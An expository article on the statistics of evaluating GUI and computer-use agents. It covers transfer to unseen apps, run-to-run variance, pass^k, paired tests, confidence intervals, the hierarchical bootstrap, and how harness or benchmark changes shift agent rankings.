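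They also tested whether agents failed because they didn't know what steps to take. Gemini wrote a short list of steps for each request without seeing the app, and five agents received these lists along with their instructions. Success rose by 3.2 points in five of the ten categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. Where the lists helped, they helped more in the original apps than in the new ones, although that difference is uncertain. Knowing the general plan was evidently not enough, and the agents probably had trouble finding the right controls in an unfamiliar layout.

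Training can still improve performance in apps that an agent has never used. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that practiced mostly on browser tasks and then did well in other environments, scoring 73.3% on AndroidWorld. The result is promising, but a final score can't separate the effect of the browser practice from that of the rest of the model's training.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2World*, provide a cleaner test, because they compare the same model before and after training. They built working copies of 50 commercial apps from 1,570 recordings of people using the originals, trained Qwen3.5-9B in 40 of them, and kept the other ten for testing. None of the test tasks appeared in the training. The gains were:

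- 19.2 points on familiar procedures with new details
- 22.2 points on new procedures in the training apps
- 13.6 points in the ten unseen apps, from 39.2% to 52.8%.

The agent didn't gain most on the familiar procedures, so it probably hadn't mainly memorized sequences. The smaller gain in unseen apps suggests that some of what it learned was specific to the training apps, although the tasks in the unseen apps also differed in difficulty.

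All 50 copies came from the same construction process, so even the unseen ones may have shared features with the training apps. Benchmarks from other developers are a harder test. The trained model gained 5.4 points on AndroidWorld, 8.9 on MobileWorld's GUI-only tasks and 11.1 on AndroidDaily, compared with 20.2 on Wang and colleagues' own benchmark. The skills it learned therefore transferred to other benchmarks, but the improvement would have looked roughly two to four times as large if the model had been tested only on Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

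## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

A GUI agent can set an alarm correctly in one run and fail in the next, even when the tester changes nothing. Many published scores are based on a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes this practice and adds that papers which average several runs rarely report how many. A difference of a few points between two such scores may be due to chance, and the amount of random variation to expect depends on its source.

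### Three sources of variation

A score can come out higher or lower for three separate reasons:

- The agent's random choices. The agent may tap the "Alarm" tab in one run and the search bar in another. Testers measure this by repeating a task from the same initial state.
- Changes in the environment. The clock app may load slowly, use a dark theme or already contain twenty alarms. Testers measure this by changing such details on purpose.
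- The choice of tasks. The benchmark's designers could have asked for a timer instead of an alarm. Repeating the alarm task a hundred times wouldn't show how the agent does with timers.

In a live test, nobody can fully separate the effects of the agent's random choices from those of the environment, because a real machine never behaves exactly the same way twice. D'Oro and colleagues still recommend separating them as far as possible. An agent's random choices affect how reliably it solves a particular problem, while changes in the environment show how well it copes with different versions of that problem.

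### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarize repeated attempts. pass@k, which also predicts the replay script's score, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. The benchmark's score is the average pass^k over its tasks.

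Suppose an "even" agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task. An "uneven" agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest. Their average success rates are identical, but their pass^5 scores are very different:

even agent: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

uneven agent: (1⁵ + 0.4⁵) / 2 = 50.5%

A user can learn which tasks to trust the uneven agent with, but can't fully trust the even agent with any. The order reverses on pass@5, where the even agent scores 99.8% and the uneven one 96.1%.

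Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. *τ-bench* gives these formulas, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If four of five runs succeed, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, which overestimates reliability on average.

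D'Oro and colleagues object to using pass@k for GUI agents. The measure comes from code generation, where a failed attempt does no harm and the tester can keep the program that works. A GUI agent's failed attempt may already have sent the wrong email. pass^k avoids this problem because an agent gets no credit for a success that follows a failure.

### Ten runs of one agent on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran the Agent S3 framework with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It completed about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs, so its result varied between runs on about 42% of tasks.

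Its successes were still spread very unevenly across tasks. Over three runs, its average success rate was 57.6% and its pass^3 was 45.4%. An agent with a 57.6% chance on every task would have a pass^3 of 19%. This agent is therefore much closer to the uneven agent in the example, with many tasks that it nearly always completes and many that it nearly always fails.

The gap between 78% and 36% shows that a single success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. However, GPT-5 is an old model by now, and newer agents may be much more consistent.

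### Testing a change on the same tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also checked whether changes to the agent, the desktop and the instructions made success more repeatable. They used two paired tests, which compare results task by task instead of comparing two averages.

McNemar's test divides tasks into those the agent completes in every run and all others. Let b be the number of tasks that become fully reliable after a change and c the number that stop being so. Tasks that stay the same carry no information about the change, and the test ignores them:

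χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 5% of the time. If 30 tasks improve and 10 get worse, χ² is 10, which is clear evidence of improvement. If 110 improve and 90 get worse, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but χ² is only 2. When 200 tasks change, a net gain of 20 could easily be due to chance.

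McNemar's test misses partial improvements, such as a task that goes from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes them by ranking the changes in each task's number of successes by size, then comparing the total rank of the gains with that of the losses.

These are the main results, with three runs for each setting:

| Change | Agent | Average success | pass^3 | Net change in fully reliable tasks |
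|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature set to zero | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% | −20* |
| | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% | +20* |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% | +19* |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% | −10 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% | −20* |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% | −1 |
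| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48* |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | +22* |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9* |

An asterisk marks a change that was significant on at least one of the two tests. For Kimi with clearer instructions, the change was significant only on the Wilcoxon test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made 24 comparisons, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance.

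Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word or action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always picked the most likely option, and set up the servers so that other requests couldn't influence its answers. Two of the three agents became more reliable. The third became less reliable, probably because always taking the most likely action can make an agent repeat a mistake that a random choice would sometimes avoid.

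None of the agents became fully repeatable at zero temperature. OpenCUA's average success rate was 25.9%, while its pass^3 was 18.0%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the remaining variation must come from the machine, for example from a window that opens half a second later. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce variation. This is good advice because a tester who does so measures a different agent from the one people use.

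The cosmetic changes affected the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position. Only Claude's decline was statistically significant. The effect is somewhat larger than the table shows, because one of the three runs in the "changed" set was an original run with the normal desktop. Claude's average fell by 2.7 points over three runs, so the two runs with altered desktops averaged about four points lower than the two they replaced.

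That is much smaller than the average shift of 16 points between visual themes in DigiWorld, but chance inflates that figure. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that most of the variation between configurations in their tests came from the agent's randomness, and that the configurations themselves accounted for only about five points. Together, the two studies suggest that surface changes usually have a modest effect but can matter a lot for individual tasks.

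Clearer instructions helped all three agents. An instruction such as "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to the open document or to every future one, and an agent may interpret it differently from run to run. GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to include details that the checker required, and people corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites, mostly because the rewrite had made the task impossible.

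Part of this gain comes from correcting faulty tasks rather than clarifying vague ones. One instruction asked for five addresses, although the checker accepted exactly three. The rewritten version asked for three, and the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three. The agent had followed the original instruction, and the benchmark was wrong. The experiment shows that unclear or mistaken tasks make agents look unreliable, but the gain probably overstates how much clearer requests would help ordinary users.

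Unclear instructions don't fully explain the inconsistency between runs, since GPT-5's pass^3 was still more than ten points below its average success rate after the instructions were rewritten. Giving the agent a plan based on its earlier runs raised GPT-5's pass^3 further, from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds, but Claude's fell slightly. The plans relied on the benchmark's scoring of those earlier runs, which a user wouldn't usually have.

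### An interval for one score

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting 95% intervals should contain the true rate.

The Wald interval, the usual textbook formula for a confidence interval, works badly with few runs. If an agent fails all three attempts at a task, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though three failures don't rule out success. D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests with three runs per configuration and found that Wald intervals contained the true value only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which contained it close to 95% of the time. For three failures out of three, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 56%.

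Let p be the observed success rate, n the number of attempts, and z the number 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval is the center plus or minus the half-width:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Tang and colleagues' ClawGUI-2B completed 20 of MobileWorld's 117 GUI-only tasks, compared with 13 for the same model before the extra training. The formula gives:

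20 of 117 (17.1%): 18.1% ± 6.8 points, or about 11% to 25%

13 of 117 (11.1%): 12.3% ± 5.7 points, or about 7% to 18%

These ranges assume that the 117 tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks. Tasks in the same app aren't fully independent, because an agent that can't find the app's search button may fail several of them for the same reason. The uncertainty about other tasks is probably somewhat larger than these ranges show.

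### Why overlap doesn't settle the question

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so the overlap here, between 11% and 18%, does not rule out a detectable effect of the training.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. If each score has a standard error of s, the typical size of its chance error, the intervals stop overlapping when the scores are about 3.9s apart, but an ordinary test for two independent samples already finds a significant difference at about 2.8s.

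For ClawGUI-2B, that test doesn't find a significant difference either. The gap is 6.0 points with a standard error of 4.5, so a 95% interval for the gain runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. But the test treats the two models as if they had attempted different tasks. They attempted the same ones, so a paired test could be much more sensitive, depending on how many successes they shared:

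| Completed by both | Only after training | Only before training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 10 tasks | 10 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 6 tasks | 14 | 7 | 0.19 |

The p-value, from an exact version of McNemar's test, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the training made no difference. All three rows have totals of 20 and 13. The top row is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, because the trained model completes every task the original did and seven more, but the improvement in the bottom row could easily be luck.

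Papers should report the result for every task so that other researchers can run paired tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting the task-by-task differences between models with their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

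### The hierarchical bootstrap

The Wilson formula assumes that runs are independent, so it doesn't work for a benchmark like DigiWorld, where runs are grouped. DigiWorld has 15 apps, each app has several scenarios (task templates), each scenario has many configurations, and the agent makes several runs in each configuration. Treating all these runs as independent would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

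D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap instead. A bootstrap creates artificial versions of an experiment by drawing repeatedly from its own results, then measures how much the score varies between them. Their version works like this:

1. Calculate the success rate in each app, then average the 15 rates. This is the benchmark score.
2. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as it has, with replacement. Some scenarios appear twice or more and others not at all.
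3. For each drawn scenario, do the same with the configurations, drawing separately for the details of the request, the data, the theme and the starting screen.
4. For each drawn configuration, draw from its runs in the same way.
5. Recalculate the benchmark score from the drawn results.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the confidence interval.

Confidence intervals have to be computed by resampling the tasks as well as the runs. Suppose an app has two tasks, and the agent passes "log out" in all three runs and fails "filter the payments" in all three. Resampling only the runs always gives a score of 50%, so the interval has no width. Resampling the tasks as well gives 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which much better reflects the uncertainty of testing only two tasks.

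D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true score. Each had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. They counted how often a supposed 95% interval contained the truth:

| What the bootstrap draws from | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
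| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Scenarios matter so much because every app in the simulation, as in DigiWorld, has easy and hard ones. Their true success rates typically differed from the app's average by about 25 points. In another simulation, where the typical difference was only eight points, the full bootstrap's intervals contained the true value every time, so they were wider than necessary. Intervals based on resampling only the runs were still far too narrow, containing the true value just 60% of the time.

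D'Oro and colleagues keep the same 15 apps in every draw because they chose them deliberately instead of sampling them at random. The interval therefore describes the uncertainty about how well an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind in these apps. It is too narrow for Android apps in general because it leaves out the chance that 15 other apps would have been easier or harder.

Treating apps as a random sample would widen the interval but not necessarily make it accurate, because a bootstrap that contains only familiar apps can't capture a systematic drop like the one on AnyAppBench's new apps. Treating apps as fixed is reasonable as long as the claim is limited to the apps in the test.

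Giving every app equal weight is also a choice. DigiWorld has 58 scenarios in its E-Commerce app and 14 in its music app, so one music scenario counts about four times as much as one shopping scenario. Someone who cares mostly about shopping would want different weights.

In DigiWorld's results, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap broadly, and D'Oro and colleagues conclude that the difference isn't statistically meaningful. They may be right, but the overlap alone isn't enough to establish this. Both models attempted the same 387 scenarios, so a better analysis would resample the scenarios repeatedly, use the same sample for both models each time, and calculate an interval for the difference in their scores.

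### How much scores vary between repeats

Some agents' scores vary very little between runs. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. Four runs scored 91.62% and one scored 87.62%, which gives an average of 90.82% and a standard deviation (the typical distance between a run's score and the average) of 1.79 points.

The results for individual tasks were just as stable. The agent fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and the other six in none. The four-point drop in the weakest run equals two tasks out of 50, so the agent must have failed both of the unstable tasks in that run. Its pass^5 for full completion is 84%, only about three points below its average of 87.2%. This agent was much more consistent than the GPT-5 agent was on OSWorld, although the tasks differ.

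Other repeated tests also found fairly small differences between runs. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (*GameWorld*, 2026) ran two Qwen3-VL models ten times each on 170 browser-game tasks, with two ways of controlling the games. Success rates were around 13%, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. With direct mouse and keyboard control, the larger model averaged 13.8% and the smaller one 12.7%. With that much variation, if each model were run only once, the smaller one would match or beat the larger one roughly one time in five.

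*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) ran seven GUI agents three times each on 120 PowerPoint tasks, and the standard deviations of the agents' scores across runs ranged from 1 to 6 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so some of that range may be due to chance. A model did part of the grading, but grading the same finished work five times barely changed the scores, so most of the variation came from the agents' runs.

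A stable average can hide unstable tasks, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 across five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job should look at repeated results for that job, even if the overall score hardly changes.

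### Repeats and new tasks

The ±1.79 points for GPT-6 Astra describe how much the score varies when the same agent repeats the same 50 tasks, not how well it would do on 50 others. The agent fully completed 44 tasks in four of the five runs, and the 95% Wilson interval for 44 out of 50 is about 76% to 94%. This interval is far wider than the variation between runs, but it is only a rough guide because Aggarwal and colleagues chose the tasks to represent a larger set instead of drawing them at random.

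*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same separation by giving every task its own success probability for a particular agent. Repeating a task gives a better estimate of its probability, while adding tasks shows how the probabilities vary. For n randomly chosen tasks with R runs each, the uncertainty about the agent's average on all such tasks is:

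squared standard error = V/n + W/(n × R)

V is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variation between attempts at the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. For the even and uneven agents from the earlier example, with 100 tasks, the formula gives:

| | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between repeats of the same 100 tasks | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
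| Standard error for new tasks, one run each | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Standard error for new tasks, five runs each | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error for new tasks, unlimited runs | 0 points | 3.0 points |

The uneven agent's score varies less between repeats, but repeating the tasks reveals less about how it would perform on new ones. However many times the tasks are repeated, its score still depends heavily on how many easy tasks the benchmark happens to include.

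A tester who can do 500 runs could give the uneven agent 100 tasks five times each, for a standard error of 3.4 points, or 500 different tasks once each, for 2.0 points. The larger set is better for estimating average ability. Repeats are necessary for measuring pass^k, and they are the only option when the benchmark has no more tasks. With enough runs on OSWorld's 369 tasks, for example, a tester can compare two agents precisely on those tasks, but can't learn much about how they would perform on the millions of other things people do on their computers.

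## When a change of protocol changes the ranking

A change of protocol can move every agent's score without changing which agent is best. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, an open model for operating interfaces, at 60.9% on AndroidDaily, 43.9% on MobileWorld's GUI-only tasks and 32.4% on MobileWorld-Real, a test on real phones with Chinese apps. Its rank could still be the same on all three if other agents' scores rise and fall with it.

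Suppose agent A leads agent B by d points, and a new protocol changes A's score by a points and B's by b points. Then:

new lead = d + a − b

If agent A leads agent B, a new protocol that lowers both scores by 20 points doesn't change A's lead. B overtakes A only if the new protocol makes B gain more on A than the original lead. In the MobiBench experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 scored between 4.72% and 32.68% depending on how the harness presented the screen, but it beat GPT-4.1 mini with all six formats.

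### Counting the pairs that swap

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same agents agree. It considers every possible pair of agents and counts how many keep their order and how many swap:

tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep their order.

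Tang and colleagues' reruns with ClawGUI-Eval, which fixes the settings for each model, provide a real example. Fourteen open models have both a published and a rerun score on ScreenSpot-Pro. They form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, of which seven swap:

tau = (84 − 7) / 91 ≈ 0.85

| Ahead in the published scores | Ahead in the rerun | Published gap | Rerun gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.20 | 0.06 |
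| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-G² | 2.10 | 5.69 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.10 | 1.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GUI-G² | 1.00 | 3.85 |
| StepGUI-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | MAI-UI-2B | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | UI-Venus-1.5-2B | 0.10 | 2.46 |

Every pair that swapped order was at most 3.2 points apart in the published scores. Another 15 pairs were that close but kept their order, as did all 69 pairs that were further apart. The 3.2-point limit doesn't hold on OSWorld-G, another grounding test, where MAI-UI-8B trailed GUI-Owl-1.5-4B by 3.6 points in the published scores but overtook it in the rerun.

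The number of places a model loses depends on how many other models have similar scores. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B lost only 1.4 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but fell three places. UI-TARS lost 7.5 points but fell just two places, from twelfth to last.

These reruns probably understate how much independent papers disagree, because Tang and colleagues were trying to match each developer's result. A team that only needs baselines for its results table may use the same prompt and image size for every model, even if they suit some models badly. The two models whose developers never published their settings, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B, account for three of the seven swaps.

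### Same agents, one setting changed

The most informative experiments keep the agents and tasks the same and change one part of the protocol. Gu and colleagues did this when they gave their command-line phone agents four extra tools for files and databases. These are the AndroidWorld results, averaged over three runs:

| Agent software | Model | Commands only | With extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
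| mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| | MiniMax M2.7 | 57.2% | 58.3% |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% | 61.5% |
| Terminus-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% |
| | MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% |

With the tools, GPT-5.3 Codex rose from last to second in mini-swe-agent and from last to first in Terminus-2. Its lead over Sonnet in Terminus-2 is only 3.4 points, about as much as Sonnet's score varied between runs, so the order of those two is uncertain. But Codex also went from 6.3 points behind MiniMax to 8.0 points ahead in Terminus-2, which is much harder to explain by chance.

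Mixing harnesses on a leaderboard can also change the apparent ranking of models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with Browser-Use and 36.7% with SeeAct, while OpenAI's o3 scored 39.0% with SeeAct. Sonnet leads by three tasks when each model's best listed score is used, but o3 leads by seven when both use SeeAct. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance. The harnesses differ much more clearly in cost. Sonnet's evaluation cost about $1,577 with Browser-Use and $246 with SeeAct.

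Researchers can also rescore the same runs with a different method, so that chance differences between attempts don't affect the comparison. *An Illusion of Progress?* does this with WebJudge, a model judge that lists a task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on about 85% of runs and produced much the same ranking of agents.

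Other changes to the scoring do reorder agents. Abhyankar and colleagues' efficiency weighting put Agent S2 ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld. In MobileWorld's original results, the framework with Gemini 3 Pro led the one with GPT-5 by 1.6 points on the GUI-only tasks but trailed it by 5.4 on the full set. The Gemini version fell behind because it did badly on tasks where it had to ask the user a question.

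### Harness studies from coding and terminal work

Researchers have studied the effect of harnesses on rankings more systematically in coding and command-line tasks than in GUI tasks. The results are indirect evidence about GUI agents, and at first they seem to conflict.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of similar ability on 100 coding tasks, with two runs in each of three harnesses. The "improved" harness shortened the context and retried failed tool calls. The "full" harness also checked the model's work and could restore an earlier state.

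| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

Each model comes first in one harness. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and the order reverses in six of them. Six is the maximum, because any two models must finish in the same order in at least two of the three harnesses. If the order in each harness were random, six reversals would occur nearly half the time. The experiment is good evidence that changing the harness can move a score by 8.5 to 13 points, but the reversals suggest little more than that these models were too close to rank.

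*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger shifts on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 31. In the PI harness, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38. GPT also led in the two other harnesses that ran both models. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run, but GPT set its own limits on most of its commands.

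The experiment counts only one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, though GPT's 19-task lead in PI is very unlikely to be. So the results are strong evidence that the harness changed the gap, but weaker evidence that it reversed the order. A second benchmark, TUA-Bench, offers some support for the reversal, because Claude again led only in OpenHands, but on a third, ALE-CLI, GPT led in all four harnesses.

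Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated runs with the same settings to see how much the results changed. On 45 hard tasks, either a rerun or a change of harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, while a change of model changed 26%. On a set of 447 tasks, the four models they tested ranked in the same order in every harness.

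Liu and Han did find some harness effects. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode harness than with the other two, probably because OpenCode didn't let the model continue answers that had reached the length limit. The drop didn't change the model's rank, because the next model down was further behind. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, so OpenCode's disadvantage with one model didn't carry over to another.

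*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found a stable order. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 long AI research tasks, with three runs in each harness setting. The models ranked in the same order with Claude Code, with each developer's own harness and with OpenCode. The test is slightly weaker than it sounds because Claude Code is Opus's own harness, so two of the three settings were the same for Opus. In Claude Code, Opus led GPT-5.5 by 7.6 points on average, and neither of the other settings raised GPT-5.5's score by more than 1.9 points.

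The studies are easier to reconcile when we consider how far apart the models' scores are. Changing the harness can easily reorder models with similar scores, and it can overturn a larger lead if it exposes a weakness that only one model has. Otherwise, the order mostly holds. Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) recommends about five per set-up, based on tests of coding agents on scientific tasks.

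Changing the harness may change the ranking of models more often on GUI benchmarks than on coding benchmarks. Every coding harness gives the model text, while one GUI harness may give it a raw screenshot and another a labeled list of buttons. This difference matters most for models that are bad at locating things on the screen, so it should matter less as models get better at that.

### Same agents, different benchmarks

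Switching benchmarks usually changes the tasks, environment and checker together. Comparing rankings across benchmarks can therefore show that an agent's lead is limited to one test, but not which part of the protocol is responsible.

Rankings change considerably even between two grounding tests. In Tang and colleagues' reruns of the same 14 open models on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, 23 of the 91 model pairs change order from one test to the other (Kendall's tau = 0.49). GUI-Owl-1.5-2B beats UI-Venus-7B by 5.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and loses to it by 7.4 on OSWorld-G. The developers' published scores have the same reversal, so an error in the reruns is unlikely to explain it.

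The ranking of phone agents is more stable between AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, at least when one team runs all the tests. Gu and colleagues ran three GUI agents and four command-line agents on both. Only 2 of the 21 pairs of agents changed order (Kendall's tau of 0.81), and the three GUI agents kept their order. In one of those pairs, Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex was 4.9 points behind MAI-UI-8B on AndroidWorld but 9.9 points ahead on MobileWorld. The command-line agents had 12 tools on MobileWorld and only four on AndroidWorld, which may have contributed to the change.

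Adding published scores for three more GUI agents changes the comparison. UI-Venus-1.5-30B has the highest AndroidWorld score of the ten, at 77.6%, but its 17.1% on MobileWorld puts it seventh. Gu and colleagues couldn't rerun it because its evaluation code isn't public, so differences in the testing software may explain part of the drop. The tasks also differ a lot. Kong and colleagues report that MobileWorld tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld, and that 62.2% of them involve several apps, compared with 9.5% on AndroidWorld.

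A benchmark also stops distinguishing the best agents once they complete nearly every task. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models that completed 100% of AndroidWorld tasks, so no future agent can score higher. Desktop benchmarks have the same problem. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were almost tied on OSWorld but far apart on OSWorld 2.0.

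The most extreme reversal involves a replay script from D'Oro and colleagues. On MobileWorld, the script scored higher than the model it copied, but on DigiWorld it scored 39 points lower than the model it copied there. An agent that has learned a benchmark's solutions could lose its lead in the same way.

### Comparisons across papers

Scores from different papers are the weakest basis for a ranking, because each team may have chosen its own harness, checker and list of tasks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, one team tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web. Two of them, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use, had previously been reported to succeed on close to 90% of WebVoyager tasks. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled any disagreements.

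Operator completed 61% of the tasks. Browser Use, Agent-E and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.5 all did worse than SeeAct, a simple, older agent from early 2024. Two agents that had looked about equally good were far apart. These agents are now out of date, but any ranking based on scores that developers report for themselves could change in the same way.

WebVoyager's tasks were part of the problem. A basic agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the Online-Mind2Web test, agents also started on the relevant website and were told not to use Google, and people replaced the automatic judge. The comparison shows that the published scores were a poor guide to which agent was better, but not how much each change mattered, because they were all made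 at once.

### Which leads have held

These comparisons, sorted by the size of the original lead, show why no single threshold in points guarantees that a ranking will hold when the protocol changes. A negative number means that the other agent moved ahead.

| Original leader and rival | What changed | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 | Harness, from OpenHands to openJiuwen | 38.1 | 25.4 |
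| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | Extra tools in mini-swe-agent | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | Extra tools in Terminus-2 | 10.0 | −3.4 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B, Seed 1.8 | Benchmark, from AndroidWorld to MobileWorld | 6.9 | −35.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B, UI-Venus-7B | Benchmark, from ScreenSpot-Pro to OSWorld-G | 5.9 | −7.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, MAI-UI-8B | Benchmark, from AndroidWorld to MobileWorld | 1.2 | 16.9 |

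The largest leads remained when the harness changed. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' command-line tests, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came fourth and fifth out of five models in all four harnesses, while the order of the top three varied. On Liu and Han's 45 hard coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed at least 11 more tasks than any other model in every harness.

A large lead is less secure when the tasks change. UI Voyager led Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 15.5 points on AndroidWorld but lost that lead on new tasks in the same apps. A small lead can also turn out to be real. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's lead held on MobileWorld, but nobody could have known that it would from its 1.2-point lead on AndroidWorld.

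## Shared protocols and verified leaderboards

Researchers can compare GUI agents fairly by running every model in the same harness or by letting every agent use its own best harness. The two methods can produce different rankings because the first compares only the models, while the second compares each model combined with its harness.

### The same harness or the best harness

Testing models in a common harness shows which one works best with that software. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether a new model is better than an old one, and it also helps a company that has already built its harness and only has to choose a model. But the harness may suit some models badly. A model trained to give screen positions may do poorly in a harness that expects element numbers, even if it would beat the other models when run in its own harness.

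Letting each agent use its best harness shows which complete agent works best today, which is what most buyers want to know. But it can disadvantage open models that nobody has built a good harness for, and small teams that can't spend months on tuning. It also rewards developers who tuned their harness on the benchmark's own tasks.

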